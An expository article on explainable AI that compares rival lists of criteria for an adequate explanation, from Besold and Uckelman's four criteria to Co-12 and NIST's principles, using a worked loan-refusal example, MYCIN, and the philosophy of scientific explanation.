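# Criteria for explainable AI and whether current methods meet them

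## What explainable AI is and why its goal is unsettled

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. They may build a system, use it at work, check it for a regulator or be affected by its decisions. An explanation here is information that helps its recipient understand why or how the system produced an output.

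Explainable AI exists as a field because engineers build most AI systems today by training a model rather than writing decision rules by hand. A model is a mathematical function with anywhere from a handful to many billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples well. The trained model may predict very accurately even though nobody, including its makers, can usefully explain why it gave a particular answer. Researchers call such a model a black box.

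Many methods exist for explaining black boxes, but researchers do not agree on the criteria (sometimes called "desiderata") that an explanation must meet to be adequate. An engineer told to make a system explainable therefore cannot know when the job is done.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one formula: income minus debt, both in thousands of euros, minus 10 for each missed payment. Missed payments count only if the debt exceeds €20,000. The lender approves any applicant who scores 10 or more.

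| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 25 | 1 | −5 | Refusal |
| The average applicant | 40 | 15 | 0 | 25 | Approval |

The condition on missed payments makes this formula less simple than it looks. Removing the applicant's missed payment raises the score by 10, to 5, which is still a refusal. Cutting the debt from 25 to 20 instead raises the score by 15, to 10, because the missed payment stops counting as well, and the lender approves. How much the missed payment lowered this applicant's score therefore depends on what one assumes about the debt, and large models contain many interactions like this.

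Anyone with the formula can check the refusal in a minute, but the applicant usually doesn't have it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources: secrecy, technical illiteracy and scale. The lender may keep the formula private, perhaps to stop people gaming it, or publish it as computer code that the applicant cannot read. The model may also have thousands of inputs instead of three, with so many interactions among them that even the lender's engineers lose track. Disclosure removes secrecy, and someone who can explain the code can do a lot about illiteracy. Neither helps much with scale, which most methods of explainable AI are designed to deal with.

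### Basic vocabulary

When a lender uses AI to refuse an applicant, loose talk about "the explanation" confuses the refusal itself, the software that explains it and the information the applicant receives. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that many explanation methods add a second algorithm to the AI system, so the lender runs two systems, and either can go wrong. The explaining algorithm may misdescribe a sound model or correctly describe a bad one. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a heat map over a cancer scan that highlights the hospital's name. The map correctly shows what drove the diagnosis, but the model should not have relied on the hospital's name to make it.

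It also matters which question the applicant is asking. Martens and colleagues note that "why did the system deny me credit" differs from "why am I not credit-worthy", and that even data scientists trained in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart. The loan formula answers the first question, but the second depends on whether a person with an income of 30 and a debt of 25 would actually fail to repay, and the formula's prediction may be wrong.

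A local explanation covers a single output, such as the refusal of a loan, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Explanations also differ in when they are given. A lender can announce before anyone applies that income, debt and missed payments count, or it can give an applicant reasons after refusing. Explanations given before a decision are nearly always global, because there is no individual output yet to explain.

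A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. The term can be confusing because "post-hoc" refers to the training, so the lender could publish such an explanation before anyone applies for a loan. The alternative is a directly readable model, also called "inherently interpretable," which is simple enough for its own structure to serve as the explanation. The loan formula is one, at least for a recipient who understands a conditional subtraction.

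*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes a weakness of post-hoc explanations in its definition of the field, which is that they are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The paper argues that if a second, explaining model matched the original completely, the original would already be interpretable and nobody would need the second one. This argument has force against a stand-in for the whole model, but it seems to overlook local explanations, which can be exactly true while reproducing very little of the model. For example, "With a debt of 20 you would have got the loan" is correct, but it leaves out almost everything about how the formula treats income.

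The main families of methods are these:

- Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in an output; LIME and SHAP are the best-known procedures.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change, as in the sentence about a debt of 20.
- A rule gives conditions under which the model always, or nearly always, produces the same output: here, an income of at most 30 with a debt above 20 always means refusal.
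- Directly readable models, such as short scorecards and small decision trees, let the recipient follow the calculation itself.
- Large language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots, can write their own accounts of why they gave an answer.
- Analysis of internal computations, or mechanistic interpretability, traces how the components of a neural network work together to produce an output.

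### From MYCIN to the black box

Doubts about what explanation methods deliver predate black-box models. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics by chaining together if-then rules that programmers had collected from human experts. When the program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences), the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, which would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Typing WHY again showed the next rule in the chain, about whether the patient had received steroids, and a third WHY led to the question of which bacteria were causing the meningitis.

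William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports that when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, the program's explanation facility did surprisingly little for them. His best example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not explain why it was right, because the program did not contain these reasons. The experts had left them out because the program could do its job without them.

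The case is awkward for today's field because MYCIN was about as readable as a model gets. Its WHY answers came straight from the rules it was using, so their faithfulness was hardly in doubt, yet they were still inadequate for the students. Clancey also saw that adding the missing reasons would not by itself solve the problem, because explanations have no natural stopping point. The blackened teeth can be explained by the drug's action in bone, and that action by chemical bonding, though most readers are satisfied with knowing about the teeth. He argued that how far to go depends on the recipient's purpose and prior knowledge.

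In 1983, Clancey thought of a rule's justification as an objective record of why the rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, abandoned that view. He argued that people can produce any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that a useful one would cite the previous version's shortcomings in use. He also wrote that he would have challenged the students to find cases that defeated the program and to explain why it failed.

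When machine learning replaced rules supplied by experts, neural networks had no list of rules to print out, so researchers had to find other things to show people. Van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation XAI in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It became widely used through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which formulated a programme under that name in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021).

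DARPA defined an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). Eleven teams worked on this in three ways. Some changed deep neural networks so that they would learn features people could recognise, some trained models with a more readable structure, and others treated a finished model as a black box and experimented on it to infer a simpler approximation. The explanations were meant for end users with a job to do, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue.

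Gunning and Aha wrote that it would be convenient to measure a model's explainability automatically, but that the real test is whether its explanations help people, which requires experiments with human subjects. Their framework covered the user's satisfaction, mental model (the user's picture of the system), task performance and appropriate trust. These do not necessarily improve together. A user can be satisfied with an explanation and still come away with a false picture of the system. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), reporting from one of the programme's eleven teams, found that people form "fantastically wrong" mental models of AI systems and often hold on to them. They also concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to the situation, which is roughly what Clancey had concluded.

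### One word, many definitions

While DARPA was preparing its programme, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers had no clear goal for interpretability. They kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

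The goal was unsettled partly because authors wanted different things. Some sought trust, but if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then sufficient accuracy justifies it and interpretation adds nothing. Some hoped to learn about causes, but a model trained only to find associations may not reveal them. Others wanted to check decisions for fairness, or to know whether a model would still work if circumstances changed. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The prediction was accurate because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but it would have become dangerous if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment.

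He was equally sceptical of the belief that some types of model are inherently interpretable. "Transparent" might mean that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that people understand the training procedure and can prove that it reaches a unique solution. Training a linear model can meet the last criterion, but a linear model with thousands of inputs is hard to work through. A compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Even a single weight can mislead, since the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity.

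Others have noticed the problem Lipton described. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that a House of Lords review of AI found its witnesses using "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably. Some organisations have since tried to distinguish the terms. IBM, for instance, uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for giving reasons for its output, but this usage has not become standard.

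Public bodies have not converged either. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks), state that explainability has no commonly agreed definition, and collect several:

| Body | What it means by explainability | Whose understanding counts |
|---|---|---|
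| US regulatory agencies, jointly | "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs" | Nobody in particular |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (US bank regulator) | How far bank personnel reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes | Bank staff |
| OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) | Easily understood information that lets people understand how a system reached an outcome affecting them | Those people |
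| Prudential Regulation Authority (UK) | How far one can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | Anyone without technical training, by implication |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors (defining "meaningful explanations") | Understandable, transparent and relevant insight into how a system decides or predicts | Not specified in the definition |

Suppose the lender shares the loan formula with its staff but tells the applicant nothing. This meets the Comptroller's definition and, on a natural reading, the joint American one, but not the OECD's. The Comptroller's office was also one of the agencies behind the joint definition, so in 2021 the same regulator was working with one definition that mentions bank personnel and another that mentions no person.

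Gilpin and colleagues also found no common definition, metrics or benchmarks for success, and four years later Afroogh and colleagues still saw no agreement on whom explainable AI is for, what it should achieve or how to measure its success. A single definition may be the wrong thing to seek, because an explanation that serves one person may be useless to another. Gilpin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car processed its inputs, the passenger wants to hear that it was saving a life, and a court wants to establish who pays for the wall. Martens and colleagues consider a "good" explanation an ill-defined target because it depends on the recipient, goal and context.

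Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, also accept that explanations depend on context, but they argue that a true reason is not always an explanation. They too start with a bank that has refused someone a loan. In their view, "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a true reason for the refusal, but it usually explains nothing, just as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why there will be no more candy. They hold that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They then suggest criteria that explainable decision systems should meet.

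## What an explanation must do for the person who asks

Besold and Uckelman reach their criteria by arguing against the view that explanations are part of the world and don't depend on who is asking. They criticize a passage in *Philosophical Explanations* where Robert Nozick supposed that a relation of correct explanation holds between truths, whether or not anybody knows about it. In his account, nothing explains itself; if X explains Y, then Y does not explain X; and if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z. Mathematicians call such a relation a strict partial order. It ranks truths by what explains what, but may not rank two truths when neither explains the other.

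Like Nozick, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim left out the audience. In their 1948 model, one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Every statement in the deduction must be true, but the model doesn't require that anyone be able to follow the deduction. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) treats this model as the turning point of the modern debate.

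Besold and Uckelman complain that Nozick asserts his relation without arguing for it, and that he never says whether it connects facts, events, objects or propositions. They also offer counterexamples. The Axiom of Choice and Zorn's Lemma are equivalent mathematical principles, so each can be proved from the other. Which one seems to explain the other depends partly on which a student learned first. They add that brute facts would have to explain themselves. This is less convincing, since it is at least as natural to say that a brute fact has no explanation.

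Their objection to chaining explanations is stronger. Suppose the lender refused the applicant because of a low score, which was partly due to a missed payment. The applicant missed the payment because wages came late, and wages came late because one of the employer's customers went bankrupt. Each step explains the one before it reasonably well, but the bankruptcy of a company the applicant has never heard of is a poor answer to the question of why the lender refused.

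Their last objection, which leads to their own account, is that Nozick does not allow for their distinction between reasons and explanations, though there are usually many true reasons why something is the case.

### "Why is that car red?"

Besold and Uckelman give five answers to this question, and a setting to suit each:

| Answer | Where it would explain |
|---|---|
| It reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres | A school physics lesson |
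| Somebody painted it red | Police looking for a blue car find the right number plate on a red one |
| Nobody painted it blue | A garage has an order to turn red cars blue |
| Red is the owner's favourite colour | A dealer is selling a red version of a model that is usually blue |
| The dealer had only red cars | Friends discuss the new car of someone who usually prefers other colours |

All five could be true of the same car, but which of them explains anything depends on what the asker already knows, why she is asking, and what she hopes to do with the answer. Their three conditions for what they call a practical explanation are based on this idea.

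The police officer can't use an answer about wavelengths, and the physics pupil learns nothing from one about the owner's tastes, so those answers fail the condition of relevance for them.

They interpret "explanatory power", the quality for which scientists prefer one theory to another, as the condition that an explanation must help the hearer act in a more informed way. A powerful theory lets scientists predict and do more than they could before. If the asker has no concept of light as having wavelengths, the physics answer won't help her do either, even if it is correct.

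They require only that an explanation be approximately true, because too much of science would fail a stricter test. Physicists replaced their model of the atom several times during the twentieth century, and it makes little sense to say that the models grew in explanatory power if none of them explained anything. Newton's mechanics still explains a great deal, even though relativity explains more.

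Besold and Uckelman's example of an explanation that is too false is that Zeus causes thunder. A person who hears this may find it relevant, and can now consider whether a sacrifice would make the thunder stop. Besold and Uckelman therefore allow that the story can meet their first two conditions, but fault it for being so far from the truth. They call it a *bad explanation*, although their third condition implies that it is not an explanation at all. They even say that if anything could count as an explanation in the right context, one could still tell good explanations from bad ones. An engineer needs to know whether closeness to the truth is a minimum standard or a matter of degree that can be traded against cost or simplicity. The example also makes "acting in a more informed way" seem too generous a criterion. A sacrifice does nothing about thunder, and presumably the new action should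 have some chance of working.

### The four criteria

To connect practical explanation to AI, Besold and Uckelman use Donald Michie's 1988 division of machine learning systems into three levels. A system is *weak* if its predictions improve with more data. It is *strong* if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. It is *ultra-strong* if it presents what it has learned so effectively that users understand it and its consequences, and then perform better together with the system than a person who has studied only the training data. In the lender's case, a loan officer who has read the system's rules should judge applications better than a colleague who has read only the old files. Michie's top level therefore depends on how a system affects its users, and experimenters have since tested for this effect in people.

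Besold and Uckelman take their first criterion more or less directly from Michie, find the second in the existing literature, and add two of their own:

- **Communicative effectiveness.** Users understand the explanation and its ramifications well enough to change how they deal with the system, to their benefit.
- **Sufficient accuracy.** The explanation is accurate enough for the system, the user and the context. It need not be perfectly accurate, and giving up some accuracy may be worthwhile if it makes the explanation easier to understand.
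- **Sufficient truth.** The explanation is truthful enough, though again not necessarily perfectly truthful.
- **Epistemic satisfaction.** The user has the impression that her search for an explanation has ended successfully.

They hold that an explanation must meet all four criteria to be adequate, and that meeting all four is enough.

### Why the methods of 2018 fell short

Their paper also surveys the methods then available and concludes that these were "not sufficient yet". The standard comes partly from an earlier paper by Doran, Schulz and Besold, who wanted an explanation to contain a line of reasoning built from input features that people understand.

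In *argument-based machine learning*, experts attach arguments to selected training examples, and the system learns its rules from the examples and arguments together. For example, a banker might note that one past applicant was a bad risk because of her debts. The output is richer than that of most learning systems, but Besold and Uckelman object that the method includes no check on whether users fully understand the rules.

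*Explanation-based learning* uses background knowledge to prove that each training example belongs to its category, then turns the proof into a more specialised theory. The proof is an explanation in the logician's sense, but even a formally correct proof may contain nothing a person would recognise as a cause or a mechanism.

Besold and Uckelman treat regression and *generalized additive models* together. An additive model computes a separate contribution for each input and sums them, so an expert can inspect the contributions one at a time. They accept that this may be enough inside a company, but the readability is a mathematical property of the model and comes with no explanation for the end user.

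The remaining approach is to replace a complicated model with a simpler representation of it. Engineers can prune branches off a large decision tree, "distil" a neural network into a small tree that imitates it, or extract rules such as "if at least three of these five conditions hold, refuse". Besold and Uckelman object that the simpler representation leaves out how the underlying algorithm works, which could matter when a court has to decide who is liable, and that the trees and rules often remain too technical for the people they are supposed to help.

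These verdicts don't obviously follow from the four criteria. Besold and Uckelman tested none of the methods on users. Nearly all their objections concern communicative effectiveness, with some concerning the accuracy of distilled trees, and none concern whether anyone found the explanations satisfying. The complaint about additive models also looks easy to fix, since someone could add a plain-language report to the model. The survey does establish that none of these methods came with any assurance that an ordinary user would understand the result. Besold and Uckelman expected commercial pressure to make this worse, because deep neural networks usually performed better than more readable systems, and companies would choose performance without regulation or market incentives to do otherwise.

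### Accuracy, truth and useful falsehoods

Two of the four criteria contain the word "sufficient", and Besold and Uckelman give no threshold for either. They say that how much truth an explanation needs is a very important question, but they set it aside.

They also barely distinguish accuracy from truth. They defend allowing imperfect truth by suggesting that the same trade-off with comprehensibility may apply, and by giving the example of a doctor who spares a patient worrying but irrelevant details. The doctor's explanation is incomplete, but everything in it may be true.

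Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, separates how an explanation represents the AI model from how the AI model represents the world. This distinction could give the two criteria separate roles, with accuracy meaning a match with the model and truth a match with the world. For example, "The formula refused you because of your debt and income" is accurate if the formula did refuse you on that basis, and "People with your debt and income don't repay" is true only if they don't. Besold and Uckelman do not propose this repair.

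An explanation can match the model in several senses. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares methods built on gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes as each input changes. One method treats the gradient itself as the explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of scores that add up to roughly the model's output. Integrated gradients explains an input only by comparison with a reference input. An engineer could apply all three correctly and get three different explanations.

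Philosophers of science have long thought about acceptable falsehoods, because scientists use them constantly. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses idealisation to defend post-hoc explanations against what he calls the rationalisation objection. The objection is that a simpler model used to explain a black box probably gives no significant understanding of it, because the simpler model computes something different and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher accepts both differences but denies that the conclusion follows, since the ideal gas law has the same two defects and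 students still learn something about gases from it.

Fleisher lists three signs that a distortion is an idealisation and not just an error. It makes the model simple enough to understand. It shows which factors make no difference, as the gas law does by setting the interactions between molecules to zero. And it makes one pattern of causes easier to see by leaving out others. For example, a biological model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Without this false assumption, the long-run benefit of sharing would be hard to see among everything else that affects bats. Fleisher thinks that LIME, which approximates a black box with a simple linear formula near one input, can show all three signs.

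This is a good reply to anyone who thinks simplified explanations are worthless in principle, but it gives much less support to any particular explanation. Fleisher more or less admits this, since explanation methods often disagree about the same decision and he grants that successful uses may be rare for now. He argues that simplified models of AI deserve the same standards as other scientific models, because scientists can only understand bat evolution or subatomic particles through models. But engineers are better placed than biologists, because they can run the black box on as many invented inputs as they like and check whether the simple model predicts its outputs. That seems a reason to hold simplified models of AI to a stricter standard.

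Sullivan asks when idealisation fails, and contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted blame from motorists to farmers, and the modellers later removed the limit. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but they make no difference to the question being asked, whereas the five-kilometre limit distorted how much of the pollution seemed to come from each group, which is what people wanted to know.

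To tell such cases apart, Sullivan proposes that researchers state the purpose of an explanation, justify the kind of idealisation they use, turn its ideals into a testable rule, and check that users understand the result and its limits. She discusses three possible rules. The first requires the explaining model to give the same output as the black box for every input. In a 2019 study she cites, the best method only came close to 85% agreement. A weaker version requires the outputs to match with some minimum probability. That might be enough for an engineer looking for faults, but a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason for it rather than the most probable one.

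Her third rule, which applies to single decisions, is that removing the inputs an explanation treats as irrelevant should not change the decision. Suppose the lender explains the refusal by the debt of 25 alone, leaving out the income of 30 and the missed payment. Someone has to decide what "remove" means before the rule can be applied. If it means setting an input to zero, the explanation passes, because somebody with no income and a debt of 25 gets no loan. If it means substituting the average applicant's values, the explanation fails, because an income of 40, a debt of 25 and no missed payments give a score of 15, which is an approval.

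Sullivan concludes that feature attribution and counterfactual explanations often fail as idealisations. She assumes here that they are meant to isolate the few factors that made the difference, and she allows that they might do better as parts of a collection in which each method makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. Her point about audiences doesn't depend on that assumption. The gas law works partly because the people who use it know where it stops working. A loan applicant who sees a zero beside "missed payments", however, doesn't know whether it means "irrelevant", "irrelevant near your current debt" or "left out to keep things simple".

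In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) prefers to drop the demand for true explanations and aim for understanding, which is possible even when an explanation is partly false. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge may understand perfectly well why it fell, even though the theory is strictly false. But Páez also discusses a man who plainly doesn't understand why his house burned down, because he blames vandals when the cause was faulty wiring. Some philosophers distinguish such cases by requiring only the central claims to be true. This is the closest this literature comes to a usable standard. Under it, a lender explaining a decision may round its numbers or leave out a small factor, but the factors it names as decisive must actually have determined the decision.

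Páez says a simplified model has to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A subway map may distort distances, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. He judges a simplified model by how well it fits the black box, whether it comes with enough information about its limits, and whether the intended user can understand it. Being open about limits is the useful addition to Besold and Uckelman's list. This takes little effort, and a recipient who knows where an explanation stops being reliable is less likely to be misled.

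Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, is willing to give up more. People commonly explain a lenient sentence by saying that the judge believed the offender was remorseful, without describing the judge's neurons. Zerilli argues that a similar account, in terms of something like beliefs and goals, is often enough to assess whether an automated decision was justified, if it also tracks how the system behaves. This condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. For example, the explanation that the cancer model was looking for tumours would track its behaviour very well until someone used it on scans from a different hospital, because the model relied on the hospital's name.

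The standard an explanation must meet also depends on its purpose. If a lender justifies a decision by telling an applicant that her income was too low, Fleisher thinks low income must actually have driven the decision. Otherwise the lender has failed to respect any right she has to an explanation. An engineer looking for faults can use a rough approximation, as long as she knows it is rough.

### Satisfied by the wrong answer

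Epistemic satisfaction is the most unusual of the four criteria and the easiest to meet dishonestly. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, asks what would be wrong with giving doctors a hypnotising explanation if the only aim were to make them trust an AI's diagnoses.

Besold and Uckelman can answer that such an explanation fails on accuracy and truth. Without thresholds, however, it is hard to say how false a comforting explanation has to be before it fails. Recipients are not much of a safeguard either. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues point out that people tend to overtrust explanations, and demonstrate in a user study that output which follows the field's own best practice can deceive them. The deception need not be deliberate, as Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, also traces it to the limits of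 explanation methods, human biases and the priorities of organisations.

Fleisher reports broad agreement among philosophers that understanding is more than the "aha!" feeling. Besold and Uckelman would agree, since the feeling is only one of their four requirements. But it is odd that they require it at all. They reject users' trust and confidence as criteria because these are subjective and vary with attitude, experience and culture, and a person's impression that her search is over is surely just as subjective.

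Requiring that the person be satisfied also gives the wrong result when she has good reason to keep asking. Suppose a loan applicant suspects discrimination, and the lender gives her a true, clear and useful explanation of the refusal. She may still reasonably want to see how the lender treated other applicants. On Besold and Uckelman's account, the explanation she received is inadequate, but it would have been adequate if she had been more easily satisfied.

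The recipient's satisfaction still has some merit as a criterion. One can always ask for the reason behind a reason, as Clancey noticed with MYCIN, and her satisfaction is a natural place to stop. An explanation that leaves her baffled or suspicious also falls short, even if every sentence is correct. It seems better to treat dissatisfaction as a sign that something may be missing, but not to count satisfaction as evidence that the explanation is good.

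### What an engineer can aim at

Besold and Uckelman hope that their criteria will guide engineers. They also write that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what each person knows and wants to know is private. If that is right, no answer from a system is guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone, which may leave engineers unsure what to build.

She doesn't need a guarantee, though. A lender can't know whether a letter will make sense to a particular applicant, but it can test whether nine in ten applicants understand it. Páez therefore refers to the *intended* user, who has a certain background, level of expertise and amount of time. Software engineers have also begun to define explainability relative to an audience.

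Kim comes closest to offering a test. He proposes that an explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation must also be reasonably accurate, and the audience must answer consistently enough to rule out lucky guesses. In one of his examples, an AI distinguishes between two red birds, a cardinal and a scarlet tanager, by the tanager's black wings. A person who has understood the explanation should be able to say that the bird would have been less likely to be a cardinal if its wings had been black. Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field, much as scientists settled by convention on a cutoff for statistical significance.

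The refused applicant shows how such a test might work. If she learns that she would have got the loan with a debt of 20, she can say what would have happened at 20, but she can only guess what would have happened without the missed payment. (The lender would still have refused.) If she needs to know that too, the explanation leaves out too much. Kim's phrase "reasonably accurate" is as vague as "sufficiently accurate", but the questions partly make up for this. The examiner can get the right answers by running the model, so a reassuring explanation with little connection to the model should produce low scores, provided the questions cover the places where the explanation is wrong.

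Another possible aim of an explanation is to help people succeed at a task. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that understanding a machine learning system consists in being able to use it successfully. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) quantifies a similar idea by calculating how much an explanation could improve a particular decision beyond what people can manage without it. The paper applies this calculation to two earlier experiments. When people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, the explanations contained useful information that people lacked, and their decisions improved. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out, and the calculation would have predicted that they would not help.

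This gives engineers a target that does not depend on anyone's private feelings, but it works only where there is a decision to improve and a way to score it. A loan officer has both, while a refused applicant may only want to know whether the lender treated her fairly, which has no obvious score.

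## Rival lists of criteria and why they differ

Besold and Uckelman's four criteria are one of many competing lists. Some have only two items, and one has seventeen. The lists often use different names for the same property or the same name for different properties. Nearly all require an explanation to match the model, but they agree much less on what the explanation should do for the person who receives it.

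### The Co-12 properties

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) drew twelve properties of a good explanation from earlier writing. They call the list Co-12 because each property's name starts with "Co".

| Concerns | Property | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation matches what the model does |
| Content | Completeness | It covers enough of what the model does |
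| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand, without tangled interactions |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and wording are clear |
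| Presentation | Confidence | It indicates how certain the model or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the recipient's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with what the recipient already knows or believes |
| User | Controllability | The recipient can correct it or interact with it |

An explanation can be complete in describing a model's inner workings or in accounting for its outputs. The loan formula does both. A simple substitute model that always gave the same outputs as a black box would account for those outputs without describing how the black box reaches them.

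A coherent explanation can easily be mistaken for a correct one. Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work on heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. Some of these maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using the model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird will probably find the map reasonable whether or not the model relied on that outline.

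Coherence is one of the two properties that researchers measure most. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included measurements, but most of these papers covered only one or two of the twelve properties, and when they covered only one, it was often coherence. Only 22% of the papers tested the method on people, and fewer than a quarter of these tests involved experts in the relevant field.

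Researchers who adopt Co-12 also tend to use only some of its criteria. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains models that classify time series, covers correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It assesses coherence by checking whether different explanation methods agree. Nauta and colleagues allow this measure, but it is an odd way to assess a property defined by what a person already believes.

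### Three shorter lists

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, tried to collect every metric a computer can calculate without human participants. They searched three databases for surveys, then followed the references to the papers that first proposed each metric. They screened 866 of 1,459 publications in full and kept 362. These contained more than 400 metrics, which they combined into 41 groups.

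They then matched the groups to seven criteria. *Parsimony* means the explanation is brief, and *plausibility* means it fits human expectations. *Coverage* means every output gets an explanation. *Fidelity*, which includes correctness and completeness, means the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. *Continuity* and *consistency* mean roughly what they do in Co-12, and *efficiency* means the method runs quickly and works on many kinds of model.

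The two teams disagree about whether consistency means that two models with the same outputs should get the same explanations. Nauta and colleagues include this requirement, but Dembinsky and colleagues reject it because the models may have reached those outputs by different reasoning. Which team is right seems to depend on the kind of explanation. "With a debt of 20 you would have got the loan" is true of any model that makes the same decisions as the formula, but a description of the formula's calculation may not be.

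*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, the US standards institute, proposed a list with a wider scope. Its first principle, *explanation*, requires only that the system supply some evidence or reasons, so even a false and unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The *meaningful* principle requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. *Explanation accuracy* requires the explanation to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. *Knowledge limits* requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. For example, a program for identifying birds should respond to a photograph of an apple by reporting that it can't find a bird.

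Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, wanted a list for people choosing explanation methods under the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to explanation for most of the uses it classes as high-risk. They started from a seventeen-item extension of Co-12 and cut it to six:

- **Faithfulness:** the explanation matches the model's behaviour.
- **Robustness:** small changes to the input don't upset it.
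- **Intuitiveness:** lay people can understand it.
- **Verifiability:** experts can compare it with what they already know.
- **Actionability:** it suggests how to change the model or its output.
- **Scalability:** computing it remains practical for large models.

A flowchart then shows which of the six criteria apply to a given use and audience. Faithfulness always applies. Lending counts as access to resources, so it also requires verifiability and actionability. Explanations for a refused applicant also need intuitiveness, while those for an auditor checking the same model need scalability instead.

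### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) thought that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He therefore surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and drew four main findings from them.

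First, explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Second, they are selective. People rarely expect the whole cause of an event, and they pick out one or two causes with some bias. Third, causes work better than probabilities. Telling a loan applicant that most people like her default is unsatisfying unless the lender can also tell her why they do. Finally, explanations are social. People use them to pass on knowledge in something like a conversation, and adapt them to what they think the other person believes.

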